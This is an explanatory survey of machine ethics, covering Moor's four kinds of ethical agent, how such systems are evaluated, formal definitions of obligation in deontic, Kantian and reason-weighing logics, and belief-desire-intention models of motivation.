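# Machine Ethics: How Artificial Agents Represent Moral Reasons and Motives, and How Well This Has Been Tested

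## What a machine-ethics system is and how such systems are tested

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy. Its researchers try to build machines that take right and wrong into account when choosing what to do. The machine may be a robot that acts on its own or a program that advises a nurse or an engineer. This work is also called artificial morality, computational ethics and robot ethics. Computer ethics, a different subject, concerns how people ought to use computers.

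Researchers usually give two reasons for studying machine ethics. First, machines are taking over tasks such as driving and looking after the elderly, where a bad choice can hurt someone and nobody can supervise every decision. Second, a programmer who writes an ethical theory as code has to settle details that a philosopher can leave vague, so the attempt may show where the theory is incomplete.

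### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The field still relies on a typology that the philosopher James Moor set out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical-impact agents are machines whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone meant them to. Qatar's robotic camel jockeys are one example, since they reduced the exploitation of children as riders. Implicit ethical agents are machines whose designers have built safety or honesty into them. A cash machine has to pay out the right sum, but its program contains no representation of honesty. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and use them in deciding what to do. Moor illustrated this kind with the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which check their options against three laws, beginning with a ban on harming human beings. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (their thoughts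 are about things in the world). Moor's prime example is normal adult humans.

Moor recommended that the field aim to build explicit ethical agents, and he argued that a machine could be one without being conscious or having free will. A chess program is not conscious, but it plays well because it receives the relevant information and processes it properly. Many people think humans need free will to resist temptation, but engineers could build a robot that has no temptations. The objection Moor took most seriously was that computers lacked common sense, a judgement he made more than a decade before large language models came into general use.

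The line between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp, and *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) allows that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. An autopilot with a fixed minimum altitude is an implicit agent. If a programmer wrote the same limit as a rule labelled "do not endanger passengers" and had the program consult it, the aircraft would fly exactly as before. Moral words in a program's code are therefore weak evidence of moral reasoning. It matters more whether the consideration behind the words can change the decision when the circumstances change.

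In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of systems that researchers have built or specified, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) objected that Moor never defines an agent and that it is debatable whether an autopilot is one. They preferred the term "ethical machine". Moor's typology is still in use, however. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassessed its value to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

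### Moral terms and motivational terms

An explicit ethical agent needs two vocabularies. For example, if a care robot brings an elderly patient her evening tablet and she refuses it, the robot's program has to choose between reminding her later, calling a nurse and letting the matter drop.

The program uses moral terms to evaluate those options. It may represent a duty to prevent harm to the patient and a duty to respect her decisions, and it may class force as forbidden and a second reminder as permitted. A program that could only sort options in this way would never act, so it also needs motivational terms, which stand for whatever moves the agent to act. Examples are the goal that the patient takes her tablet, or the intention to come back at nine o'clock, with some condition under which the robot drops that intention. A program with goals but no moral terms will hide the tablet in the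 patient's soup if that is the surest way to reach its goal.

Many moral concepts also involve the agent's motives. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of John, who intends to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and so tells her the truth. A follower of Immanuel Kant would consider John's act wrong even though Sally got good directions, because Kantians hold that the will behind an act matters more than its results. The doctrine of double effect, which several machine-ethics programs implement, also depends on intention. It allows harm as a side effect of a sufficiently good act but forbids harm as the aim or the means. A program that applies the doctrine therefore needs some way to represent what the agent is aiming at.

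Researchers can mean two different things by "belief" and "desire" when they describe a machine. Moor borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which people predict a complex system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. An observer who takes this stance can explain a robot's conduct by its "desire to perform the right action" without claiming that the robot really wants anything. Moor was willing to explain even a spelling checker this way. In a belief-desire-intention agent, by contrast, the desires and intentions are entries that the program stores and computes with, and an engineer can open the program and change them.

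### Where the moral standard comes from

Moral philosophers offer builders four main types of theory. Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one whose outcomes produce the most well-being overall. A consequentialist care robot would weigh the patient's health against her annoyance at a second reminder, and its builder would have to put numbers on both. Deontologists judge an action by whether it follows certain rules or duties, such as a duty not to override a competent patient's decision. However, rules can conflict, and adding exceptions makes them longer.

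Virtue ethicists look first at character, and would want the robot to do what a kind and honest carer would do. This is hard to program, partly because one can't tell from a single action whether an agent has the virtue in question. Particularists hold that no general principle fits every case and that rules are at best rules of thumb. A particularist robot would have to work out which features of this refusal matter, including any that didn't matter in earlier cases.

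In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, the builder of a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions judged that consequentialist ethics is practical to build and that rule-based or virtue ethics is much harder. Yet Tolmeijer and colleagues found more rule-based systems than consequentialist ones in their survey. They classed fifteen systems as deontological, nine as consequentialist, two as particularist and none as based on virtue ethics alone. This may be partly because only about a quarter of the systems involved a real or simulated robot. Most work on descriptions of cases, where a rule is easy to state and apply, whereas a robot among moving people has to predict what will happen next whichever theory it uses. About a quarter of the systems combined two or more theories, and where one theory took precedence it was usually deontology. Virtue ethics has since become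 somewhat more common. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists a handful of virtue-based systems, most of them from 2019 or later.

A builder must also decide how to put the standard into the machine. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) supplied the classification that the field uses. In a top-down system, people write the principles and the program applies them. Its behaviour is predictable, but a loose principle such as "respect the patient's autonomy" can lose some of its meaning when a programmer turns it into exact conditions. A bottom-up system learns from examples or from rewards and punishments, so nobody has to state the principle, but the system may learn the wrong one or fail on cases unlike those it learned from. A hybrid system combines the two methods. For instance, its builders might fix a list of duties and let the program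 learn from experts' scored examples which duty prevails in a conflict.

Most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues examined are top-down. A little under a quarter are hybrid, and about a tenth rely purely on learning techniques. The newest papers in their survey date from 2018, so these proportions describe the field before large language models, which learn from text. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that readers may reasonably disagree about whether a system is bottom-up or hybrid.

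### Kinds of test

Moor's comparison with chess doesn't hold for testing. A chess program wins or loses, and a thermostat turns the heating on at the set temperature or fails to, but nobody has a comparable standard for judging how a machine responds when a patient refuses a tablet. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against making too much of this, since experts and the public agree on what decent behaviour is in much of ordinary life, and true dilemmas are rare. That is a fair point about where machines should work, but it applies less to the existing tests, because many researchers have chosen life-and-death dilemmas as their examples, and people agree less about those.

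Some papers describe a program without evaluating it. Others offer a walk-through, in which the author takes a case such as the refused tablet, reports that the program recommends a second reminder, and observes that this seems reasonable. A walk-through makes a design easier to understand, and a theoretical paper may need nothing more. But the author picked the case, usually knowing what the program would do, so a good result is only weak evidence that the program would handle other cases well.

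A proof can cover every case within a model. In model checking, a program checks that a stated property holds in every possible run of a modelled system, such as that the robot never gives a tablet by force. Researchers can also derive such a property from axioms, either by hand or with a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. The guarantee covers only the model, so a robot whose program has passed such a check could still mistake a cough for a nod. It also depends on somebody having written down the right property.

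Researchers can test a program without a formal specification by collecting people's verdicts on a set of cases and counting how often the program agrees with them. Choosing whose verdicts to use is difficult. Members of the public differ across cultures and are evenly divided on matters such as euthanasia, and even widely shared views can be wrong, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. Professional ethicists also disagree, sometimes on fundamentals. Some researchers have therefore used the law as their standard, which works for traffic or armed conflict but does not cover most of daily life. For example, lying is usually legal, but few patients would want a care robot that lied to them.

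In an experiment, researchers put a robot or a simulated agent into a staged situation and record what it does. This can reveal failures of sensing and timing that written cases would not. Researchers still need a standard for judging the behaviour, and they face the same choice among rules, experts and the public.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation, a distinction that applies across these methods. A normative evaluation checks whether a system follows the theory or rules its builders chose. A descriptive evaluation checks whether its choices match people's judgements. The same robot can pass one and fail the other. If its builders adopt the rule that a refusal is always final, and the robot never offers a second reminder, it passes the normative evaluation. But it fails a descriptive evaluation based on the judgements of nurses who think a forgetful patient should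 get another chance. A program trained on the nurses' judgements might match them closely, but it would then also copy any shared habit of taking refusals too lightly. Neither evaluation shows whether the system did the right thing, since the chosen rule and the nurses may both be mistaken.

How researchers evaluate a machine-ethics system tends to depend on its design. Allen, Smit and Wallach argued that different design strategies call for different criteria of success, and Zhong and colleagues later found this pattern in practice. Among researchers who ran an evaluation, those with top-down systems mostly checked for conformity to principles, while those with bottom-up systems mostly checked for agreement with people. High scores for a rule-following program and a trained one therefore measure different things.

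Moor had suggested a way around some of these difficulties. He wrote that one can compare a robot's decisions with human decisions or ask the robot to justify them. He expected the justifications to be more credible evidence because people often disagree about the decisions. If a robot could give reasons as persuasive as those of a good human decision-maker, people would have grounds to rely on it for that type of decision. He treated whether people should let it decide as a separate question. For example, a person might justifiably want to choose her own next meal even if a robot could choose it competently.

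### What two surveys counted

To find out what researchers had built, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight library databases for the word "implementation" together with any of several names for the field. They kept 37 of about 700 results, then followed up related work and other papers by the same first authors until nothing new qualified. They ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. To qualify, a paper had to focus mainly on ethical behaviour and describe a system in enough detail for someone to implement it. The system also had to be explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations, in Moor's sense. The team excluded purely theoretical work, theses and whole books, and when an author had written several papers about similar systems, they used the most comprehensive one.

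Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory behind each system, and two computer scientists classified the technical side. They discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, except on the ethical theory of four papers. They also sent their classifications to 45 of the original authors, and 18 replied. Six agreed outright, and twelve proposed changes or further citations, mostly minor. The team then altered six entries across four papers. This was a reasonable check, although most of the authors didn't reply.

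Over half of the papers in the survey had no evaluation or only an informal one, meaning a walk-through or a remark that the results looked reasonable. About a fifth of the systems in the survey's table had no evaluation at all. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the remaining papers as divided about equally between tests and proofs, though their table lists somewhat more tests. The tests compared systems with experts about as often as with non-experts. A smaller group of tests used laws or fixed rules as the standard, including two experiments with physical robots.

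The survey also found that nearly 35% of the machines explained their output. The other two-thirds gave no justification to assess, so nobody could carry out the test that Moor thought most credible. Only 27% processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare the input in some way, for instance by entering the refused tablet as a row of numbers for harm, benefit and autonomy. That person decides which facts matter, and how much, before the program starts. Those decisions are a large part of making a moral judgment, so a correct answer may owe as much to the person as to the program. Authors also rarely released their code, so other researchers could seldom repeat a result.

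Zhong and colleagues examined a later and partly overlapping set of papers. Nearly half of the top-down papers had no evaluation, while most of the bottom-up papers had one. They suggest that many top-down proposals were never implemented far enough to test. Bottom-up systems are also easier to test because builders who train a program on examples can hold some back for testing.

The two surveys' figures are not directly comparable, because Zhong and colleagues count a walk-through as no evaluation, whereas Tolmeijer and colleagues count it as an informal one. Under the stricter rule, about half of the top-down systems in the earlier survey would also count as unevaluated, so the two sets of figures agree well. This agreement does not show whether practice improved in the years between the surveys. They share many papers, and Zhong and colleagues aimed for a representative overview of the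 field, not complete coverage.

Both teams found that the field had no common standard for evaluating systems. In 2020 it had no benchmarks, few data sets and no agreement on what the correct output would be. Five years later, Zhong and colleagues still found no shared metric, and many researchers were devising their own criteria. A few researchers have measured running time, which can be compared across systems but doesn't measure how ethical they are. Shared benchmarks had begun to spread among researchers who work with language models. Elsewhere, most of the common test environments and collections of dilemmas were not yet widely used.

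## Formal definitions of obligation, permission and wrongness

A care robot can check whether force is forbidden only if its program defines "forbidden" in terms a computer can process. Researchers have defined such terms in quite different ways. Some treat obligation as a logical operator with fixed rules of inference. Some follow Kant and count an act as wrong if its principle would be self-defeating if everyone adopted it. Others add up weighted reasons for and against each option.

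### Obligation as a logical operator

Deontic logic adds an operator, O, to ordinary logic to express what ought to be the case. If s stands for "Jones performs the surgery", then Os means that Jones ought to perform it. The other moral terms are defined using O. Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Philosophers usually explain O with possible worlds. Os is true if s holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which things are as they ought to be.

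The best-known system is standard deontic logic. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, give its rules. It contains all the tautologies of ordinary logic and two further axioms:

- O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ). If it ought to be that P implies Q, and P ought to be, then Q ought to be.
- OP → ¬O¬P. If P ought to be, then it is not the case that the opposite of P ought to be.

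The logic also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens allows inferring Q from P and "P implies Q". The second rule allows inferring OP from P, but only if the logic can prove P, so a robot can't infer from a patient's being in pain that she ought to be in pain.

These rules break down over duties that arise when somebody has failed in another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed this out in 1963. His own example, which *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) reproduces, concerns a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Bringsjord and colleagues moved it to a hospital:

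1. Os. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If Jones doesn't perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. ¬s. Jones doesn't perform the surgery.

All four sentences could be true in a real hospital. But the first axiom turns line 2 into Os → Ot, which with line 1 gives Ot, so Jones ought to tell the patient. Lines 3 and 4 give O¬t, so he ought not to tell her. By the second axiom, Ot rules out O¬t, so the four sentences lead to a contradiction. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned from these sentences could prove any act permissible, including withholding the surgery.

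The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why simple repairs don't work. Dropping the second axiom removes the formal contradiction, but Jones still both ought to tell the patient and ought not to. In logics of this type, one such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Another repair rewrites line 3 as O(¬s → ¬t), but that formula already follows from line 1. Jones operates in every ideal world, so any conditional beginning "if he doesn't operate" is trivially true there. For the same reason, if Jones doesn't operate, he also ought to tell the patient that he will.

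Conditional obligation avoids the paradox by making the condition part of the operator. O(t/s) means that t is obligatory given s. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) uses a version that ranks possible worlds from better to worse, where O(t/s) is true if t holds in all the best worlds where s holds. Suppose the best worlds are those in which Jones operates and tells the patient, and the next best are those in which he does neither. Jones operates in the best worlds, so line 1 is true. He tells the patient in the best worlds where he operates, so line 2 is true, and he keeps quiet in the best worlds where he doesn't operate, so line 3 is true. Line 4 concerns only which kind of world is actual, so it doesn't change the ranking, and the four sentences are consistent.

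The ranking does not yet determine what Jones should do once he has decided not to operate, because his unconditional duties still depend on the best worlds. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore separated ideal from actual obligations. In their logic, a conditional duty becomes an actual duty once its condition is settled, and the agent's own decisions can settle it. After Jones decides not to operate, he ideally ought to operate and tell the patient, but he actually ought to keep quiet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, since Jones could still change his mind and deciding not to do one's duty shouldn't cancel it. Anyone who built this logic into a robot would have to specify when a decision counts as final.

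Carmo and Jones's logic has nevertheless become a common basis for machine-checked ethics. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) supplied its first theorem prover. The details of the logic are still changing. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites both a 2017 paper on a conflict between some of the logic's conditions and Carmo and Jones's 2022 revision.

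### Acting only on proved permission

Bringsjord and colleagues proposed using deontic logic to control robots. A robot should perform an action only if it can prove the action permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. It should also perform every relevant obligatory action, as far as ties and conflicts allow. They preferred proofs to trials because a program that has behaved well in every test may still misbehave in the next case.

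In this method, people first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture, and translate it into formulas. They add formulas for general concepts such as time, events and medication, and for local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that the total would be no more than four million formulas. If the robot can't reach a verdict, it stops and consults its human overseers.

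Standard deontic logic only says what ought to be the case, without saying who ought to bring it about. For their example the team therefore used a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which can express that a particular agent ought to see to something. Two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. The first could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. The second could delay another patient's costly pain medication to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

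- a harsh utilitarian code under which the first robot ought to switch off the life support
- the same code with an added duty for the second robot to delay the medication
- a code that requires the second robot not to delay the medication
- the same code with an added duty for the first robot not to switch off the life support.

The team ranked the four possible outcomes, assumed that the robots fulfil their obligations, and checked whether each code guarantees the best outcome. Only the last code does, as expected, since it consists of the two prohibitions that the best outcome requires. The proof gives no reason to think the prohibitions are right, but it does show that forbidding only the delay is not enough. A gap like that would be hard to spot by reading a code with thousands of rules.

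Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that Chisholm's paradox threatened their method. Their two conditions describe robots that never do wrong, but robots will work with people who do, and will need to know how to act after someone does wrong. They also expected proofs in expressive logics to be slow, and admitted that the method is useless where nobody can state an ethical code in clear language. Another difficulty is that stopping to ask for help is itself a choice, and in intensive care it may harm the patient as much as a wrong action would.

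### Wrongness as failure to universalise

A code of this kind has to list what is forbidden. Kant offered a procedure meant to make the list unnecessary. Under his Formula of Universal Law, people must act only on a maxim, or personal principle of action, that they could also will everyone to follow.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, turned this into what they call the generalisation principle. They describe an action plan as a set of reasons C that an agent a regards as justifying an act A. The plan passes if the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way while the reasons still applied. In their notation:

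◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe what follows, P means that what follows is physically possible, and ⇒ means that the agent takes the reasons to justify the act. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with taking it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security measures and he could no longer get away with it. The theft is wrong because one of his reasons would no longer hold.

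Kim and colleagues call the filled-in formula a test proposition, and they use observation to decide whether it is true. For example, one could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. An ambulance driver may plan to use the siren whenever it would shorten the journey. This plan also fails if other drivers would ignore sirens that sounded on every trip. Ethical theory supplies the test proposition, and surveys or machine learning only help to decide whether it is true. This separation is meant to prevent a machine from inferring what people ought to do from what they in fact do. Besides passing the generalisation test, an act must respect other people's autonomy and produce at least as much utility as any available alternative that passes those two tests.

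They borrowed the notation of modal logic but deliberately gave no rules of inference or formal semantics, so a theorem prover could not work with their principle as it stands. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote one that a prover can use. A maxim in this system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, for example: when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get money. The main definitions are as follows:

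- An agent wills a maxim if the agent does the act in every possible world where the circumstances hold.
- A maxim is effective if its goal comes about exactly when the agent wills it.
- A maxim is not universalisable if it is ineffective when everyone wills it.
- A well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

The emphasis on effectiveness comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who asks whether an act would still achieve its goal if everyone adopted the maxim. On another reading of Kant, a maxim fails if universal adoption would make the act impossible. That test rules out false promises, which need a convention of promising, but not killing, which remains possible however many people do it. Korsgaard's test can rule out a mother killing her crying children in order to sleep. If all mothers did this, she could have been killed as an infant herself, so the maxim undermines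 her goal in adopting it.

Singh added these definitions to Carmo and Jones's logic in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. The intended explanation is that a lie works only if someone believes it, and nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it, whereas a joke only has to amuse. Isabelle also proved that one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard had argued that such a murderer conceals his purpose, so the maxim is really about lying to a liar.

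The printed proofs don't follow these arguments, however. The steps showing that lying is prohibited depend on the condition that the maxim is well-formed, and use neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption that universal lying destroys belief. Singh introduced this condition to exclude empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", where the circumstances already contain the act. But the formula is much stronger, because it requires the implication from circumstances to act to be false at every possible world. In this logic, an implication is false only where its first part is true and its second part is false. A well-formed maxim is therefore one whose circumstances hold in every world and whose act the agent never performs. No agent can will such a maxim in the defined sense, so the case in which everyone wills it never arises, and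 the maxim counts as not universalisable by default.

The same steps would prohibit joking. A separate proof derives the conclusion that joking is permissible, so its assumptions probably contradict one another. If they do, Isabelle could have derived anything from them. Singh notes that the proof about the murderer doesn't use the common-sense assumptions. The three verdicts agree with Korsgaard's, but the proofs are not evidence that her reasoning produced them. A better condition would require only that the circumstances hold without the act in some world, though the proofs would then have to be redone.

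### A false promise in Olson's logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also starts from Korsgaard's reading, but defines effectiveness in terms of cause and effect. The system is called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. In the main example Karli wants money to travel, and considers promising her friend Jan to repay a loan that she has no intention of repaying. Her maxim is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

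The first part is the act and the second is the purpose. Unlike Singh, Olson leaves out the circumstances, because people can tailor them until a bad maxim passes the test.

The program next turns the maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. The law covers every agent who has the purpose. "Jan" becomes "some agent", since requiring everyone to deceive Jan in particular would be absurd. The resulting law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.

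The program then supposes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible, and otherwise it is permissible. To find the contradiction the program needs three facts about the world:

- Someone besides Karli wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

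The first fact and the universal law together imply that somebody makes a false promise. It follows from the third fact that nobody believes promises any longer, and from the second that promising no longer gets anyone money. Under the rule that whoever wills something also wills what follows from it, Karli wills that her false promise not cause her to have money. But another rule states that acting on a maxim entails that the act causes its purpose, so in willing her maxim she also wills that her false promise cause her to have the money. The logic doesn't allow an agent to will both a thing and its opposite, so the maxim is impermissible.

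The derivation is clear, but the third fact is too strong, because in reality people go on believing promises even though some are false. This makes the universal law unnecessary to the proof. Suppose that Karli is the only person who ever makes a false promise. Her maxim entails that she makes it and that it gets her the money. By the second fact Jan must believe her, and by the third nobody makes false promises, including Karli, which is a contradiction. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most were false, the proof would need the universal law, and it would also need to assume that many people want travel money.

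Olson's second example does need the universal law. Karli plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. The program includes the facts that her plan works only if nobody murders her and that somebody else wants the same job. A single murder is consistent with these facts, but under the universal law the other person murders Karli and her plan fails. The logic permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, because cutting remains an effective way to save lives when every surgeon does it. A plain rule against harm would need an exception for surgery.

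### Failed plans and missing facts

In Olson's logic, acting on a maxim entails both that the agent does the act and that the act causes the purpose. Under a third rule, if an agent does an act that causes something, that thing happens. Together these rules imply that everyone who acts for a purpose achieves it. The logic therefore can't describe John's failed attempt to deceive Sally about the way to work, because if he gave her directions in order to mislead her, it follows that he misled her. The program can still evaluate the maxim of misleading people by giving directions, but it can't record that John acted on it.

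Olson's explanation of the rule claims less than the formula does: a rational agent must *take* the act to be a cause of the purpose. Writing the rule that way would allow for mistakes, but the false-promise proof would then fail. Karli would will that she believes her promise will work, which doesn't contradict willing that it won't. The proof would need some further principle to connect the two. Kim and colleagues have less trouble with mistakes, because their plans include only what the agent regards as justifying the act. They can still test the plan of a thief whom the police catch outside the shop.

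The purposes lead to another odd result. In a third example, Karli never helps anyone, in order to have time for leisure. The program derives that her maxim is impermissible from the premises that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without help. Olson defines an obligation to do something for a purpose as the impermissibility of omitting it for that purpose, so Karli must help somebody in order to have time for leisure. Kant thought that people should help one another, but not for the sake of their own leisure.

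All these systems depend on facts that people must supply. Singh and Olson wrote theirs by hand, and Kim and colleagues would collect them by observation. A false entry, such as the claim that one false promise destroys all trust, can make a program too harsh, but a missing fact is more dangerous. Olson's program permits a maxim whenever it finds no contradiction, so it may permit Karli's plan if its facts don't include that promises depend on trust. A robot under Bringsjord and colleagues' scheme would be safer in this respect, since it does not act until it has found a proof.

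Someone also has to describe the act before the universalisation test can be applied. Olson points out that murdering Jan could be described as "destroying a collection of cells". Singh's example is a maxim that lets people named John Doe lie for money, which passes because too few people share the name for their lies to undermine trust. A poor description can also make the test forbid an acceptable act. Some critics of Kant have worried that a man's maxim of marrying a man would fail, since humanity would die out if all men did this. Kantians reply that his maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can adopt. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing which features of the case matter morally, a judgement the test was supposed to make unnecessary. Singh and Olson both accept this as a limitation.

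### Obligation as a balance of reasons

The third approach defines obligation by weighing reasons. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) treat a reason as a fact that counts for or against an option and has a numerical weight. They draw on philosophers who hold that most ethical theories fit this pattern and differ mainly in what they count as a reason. A utilitarian counts consequences, while W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, counts promises as well as benefits.

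In the team's example, you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece, who stole a toy from another child earlier in the day, is looking at it. The promise and your own pleasure are reasons for eating the cake, each with a weight of 2. The niece's hunger (weight 3) and her pleasure (2) are reasons for giving it to her, and the theft (3) is a reason against. Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2.

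Some facts affect the outcome only by changing the weight of a reason. An undercutter cancels a reason, as when your mother releases you from the promise. An attenuator weakens one, as when your niece sincerely regrets the theft, and an amplifier strengthens one. Alcaraz and colleagues draw this as an argumentation graph, in which arrows run from reasons to options and from modifying facts to the reasons they affect. The program begins with the facts that nothing else modifies and works towards the options. In the simplest version, the regret has weight 2 and reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, while the release reduces the weight of the promise to 0. Giving the cake away now scores 4 and eating it scores 2, which reverses the verdict. If only one of the two new facts held, the options would tie.

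An option is permissible if no other option has a higher score. It is required if it is the only permissible one, and anything that isn't permissible is forbidden. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, because people usually think they may do many things that are slightly less than the best. Here, an option that falls short by a tenth of a point is forbidden, and with finely graded weights there will be few ties, so nearly every choice has one required option.

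*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) also sums the strengths of reasons, but calls simple summation controversial. One problem is that summation may count the same need twice, for example if the graph contains both "the niece is hungry" and "the niece has had no lunch". *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) leaves more to the user. It attaches weights to the possible solutions of a dilemma, and the user decides how serious a violation of an ethical assumption she will accept.

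Alcaraz and colleagues' program learns the weights from cases with known verdicts, so no one has to know them in advance. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The program starts with ten candidate lists of weights and scores each by how many training cases it gets right. It then keeps the better lists, combines parts of some to make new ones and changes a weight at random. After 100 rounds it returns the best list.

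To test this, the team generated random graphs and used their own definition to calculate the correct verdicts. They trained the program on 200 cases and tested it on 300 others. It gave the right verdict in roughly 90% of the test cases when the graph had 50 considerations, and in well over 80% when it had 100. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one.

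Much of this success came from the graphs. With every consideration weighted equally and no training, the program was still right in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. Training added between 22 and 28 percentage points. In a real application, someone would first have to draw the graph, deciding which facts are reasons, which options they support and what cancels them. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest asking professional ethicists. Their experiment shows that the algorithm can recover weights when the definition of obligation is correct by construction, but it used no human verdicts and so doesn't test whether real moral judgements have this form.

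### What a formal definition can establish

Researchers can check a definition's consistency without using human verdicts. Singh used Nitpick, a program that searches for small models in which all the axioms are true. It found one, so the Kantian axioms don't contradict one another. It also found a model of the underlying logic in which the Kantian axiom is false, so the axiom adds something that the logic doesn't already imply. Singh also discovered that the axiom leads to inconsistency if it covers empty maxims like the one about breakfast, a point that philosophers had not discussed.

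A formal proof also makes explicit which assumptions each step uses. Readers can therefore see that the proof about lying doesn't depend on trust, or that the one about Karli's promise doesn't depend on the universal law. Both gaps would be easy to miss in an ordinary essay.

A consistent and explicit definition may still fail to capture what people mean by "wrong". Singh tried to address this with eight tests based on Kantian philosophy. They check, for example, that obligations never contradict each other, that the same obligations apply to everyone, and that the system can prohibit both acts that rely on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. The new system passed all eight. The underlying logic passed none, and a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two. But Singh used the tests while developing the system, so the system was bound to do well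 on them. None of the tests requires the system to permit a harmless maxim, and a rule that prohibited every well-formed maxim could pass those that require prohibitions. A more informative test would include many ordinary, harmless acts, judged by people who had no part in writing the definition.

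## Formal definitions of desire, intention and character

If a robot proves that a second reminder is obligatory, some part of its program must still turn that conclusion into an act. This requires motivational terms, such as desire and intention, which researchers have defined less fully than obligation. Most of the difficulties arise in relating these terms to obligation.

### From desire to intention to act

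The best-known design, the belief-desire-intention model, derives from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone may want both to see a film and to stay at home. Once she intends to see the film, she stops weighing the two, works out how to get to the cinema and turns down invitations that clash. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a logic for programs based on this model in 1991.

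A care robot built on the model would run through a cycle. It first updates its beliefs, for example that the patient has refused her tablet and that her doctor wants her to take it by ten. It then lists the desires it could act on, which may conflict: that she takes the tablet, that she rests undisturbed, that its own battery is charged. It discards any that it believes impossible or that clash with its existing intentions, and commits to one of the rest, which then becomes an intention. The robot looks up a plan for it (drive to her room at nine, remind her, offer the tablet), carries out the first step, and checks its beliefs again.

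The builder must also decide when the robot gives up an intention. A "blindly committed" agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A "single-minded" agent also drops the intention if it comes to believe success is impossible, and an "open-minded" agent drops it when it no longer has the underlying desire. If the doctor cancels the prescription at half past eight, and the robot no longer desires that the patient take the tablet, only the open-minded version drops the intention. The other two would still act on it, which could harm the patient.

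The model doesn't explain where the desires come from. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, tried to explain this by distinguishing goals from motivations. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, while a motivation is a standing feature of the agent that gives it reasons to adopt goals. Greed, for instance, doesn't specify any state of affairs, but it may lead an agent to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

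One formal account represents a motivation by its kind, a number for its strength, and a marker for whether that strength is fixed or can change. Hunger, for example, grows while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The agent also has a store of known goals. A function assigns each set of goals a number for how far achieving it would satisfy the agent's motivations, given the goals it already has, and the agent adopts the set with the highest number. It abandons goals in the same way. On this account, a table that supports someone's computer is an agent because it serves a goal, but only something with its own motivations is an autonomous agent.

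The agent "generates" a goal by picking one from a list it already has. The framework contains no moral terms. If robbing a bank is on the list and greed is the only strong motivation, the agent adopts that goal. A duty could prevent this only if the builder turned it into another motivation and made it strong enough.

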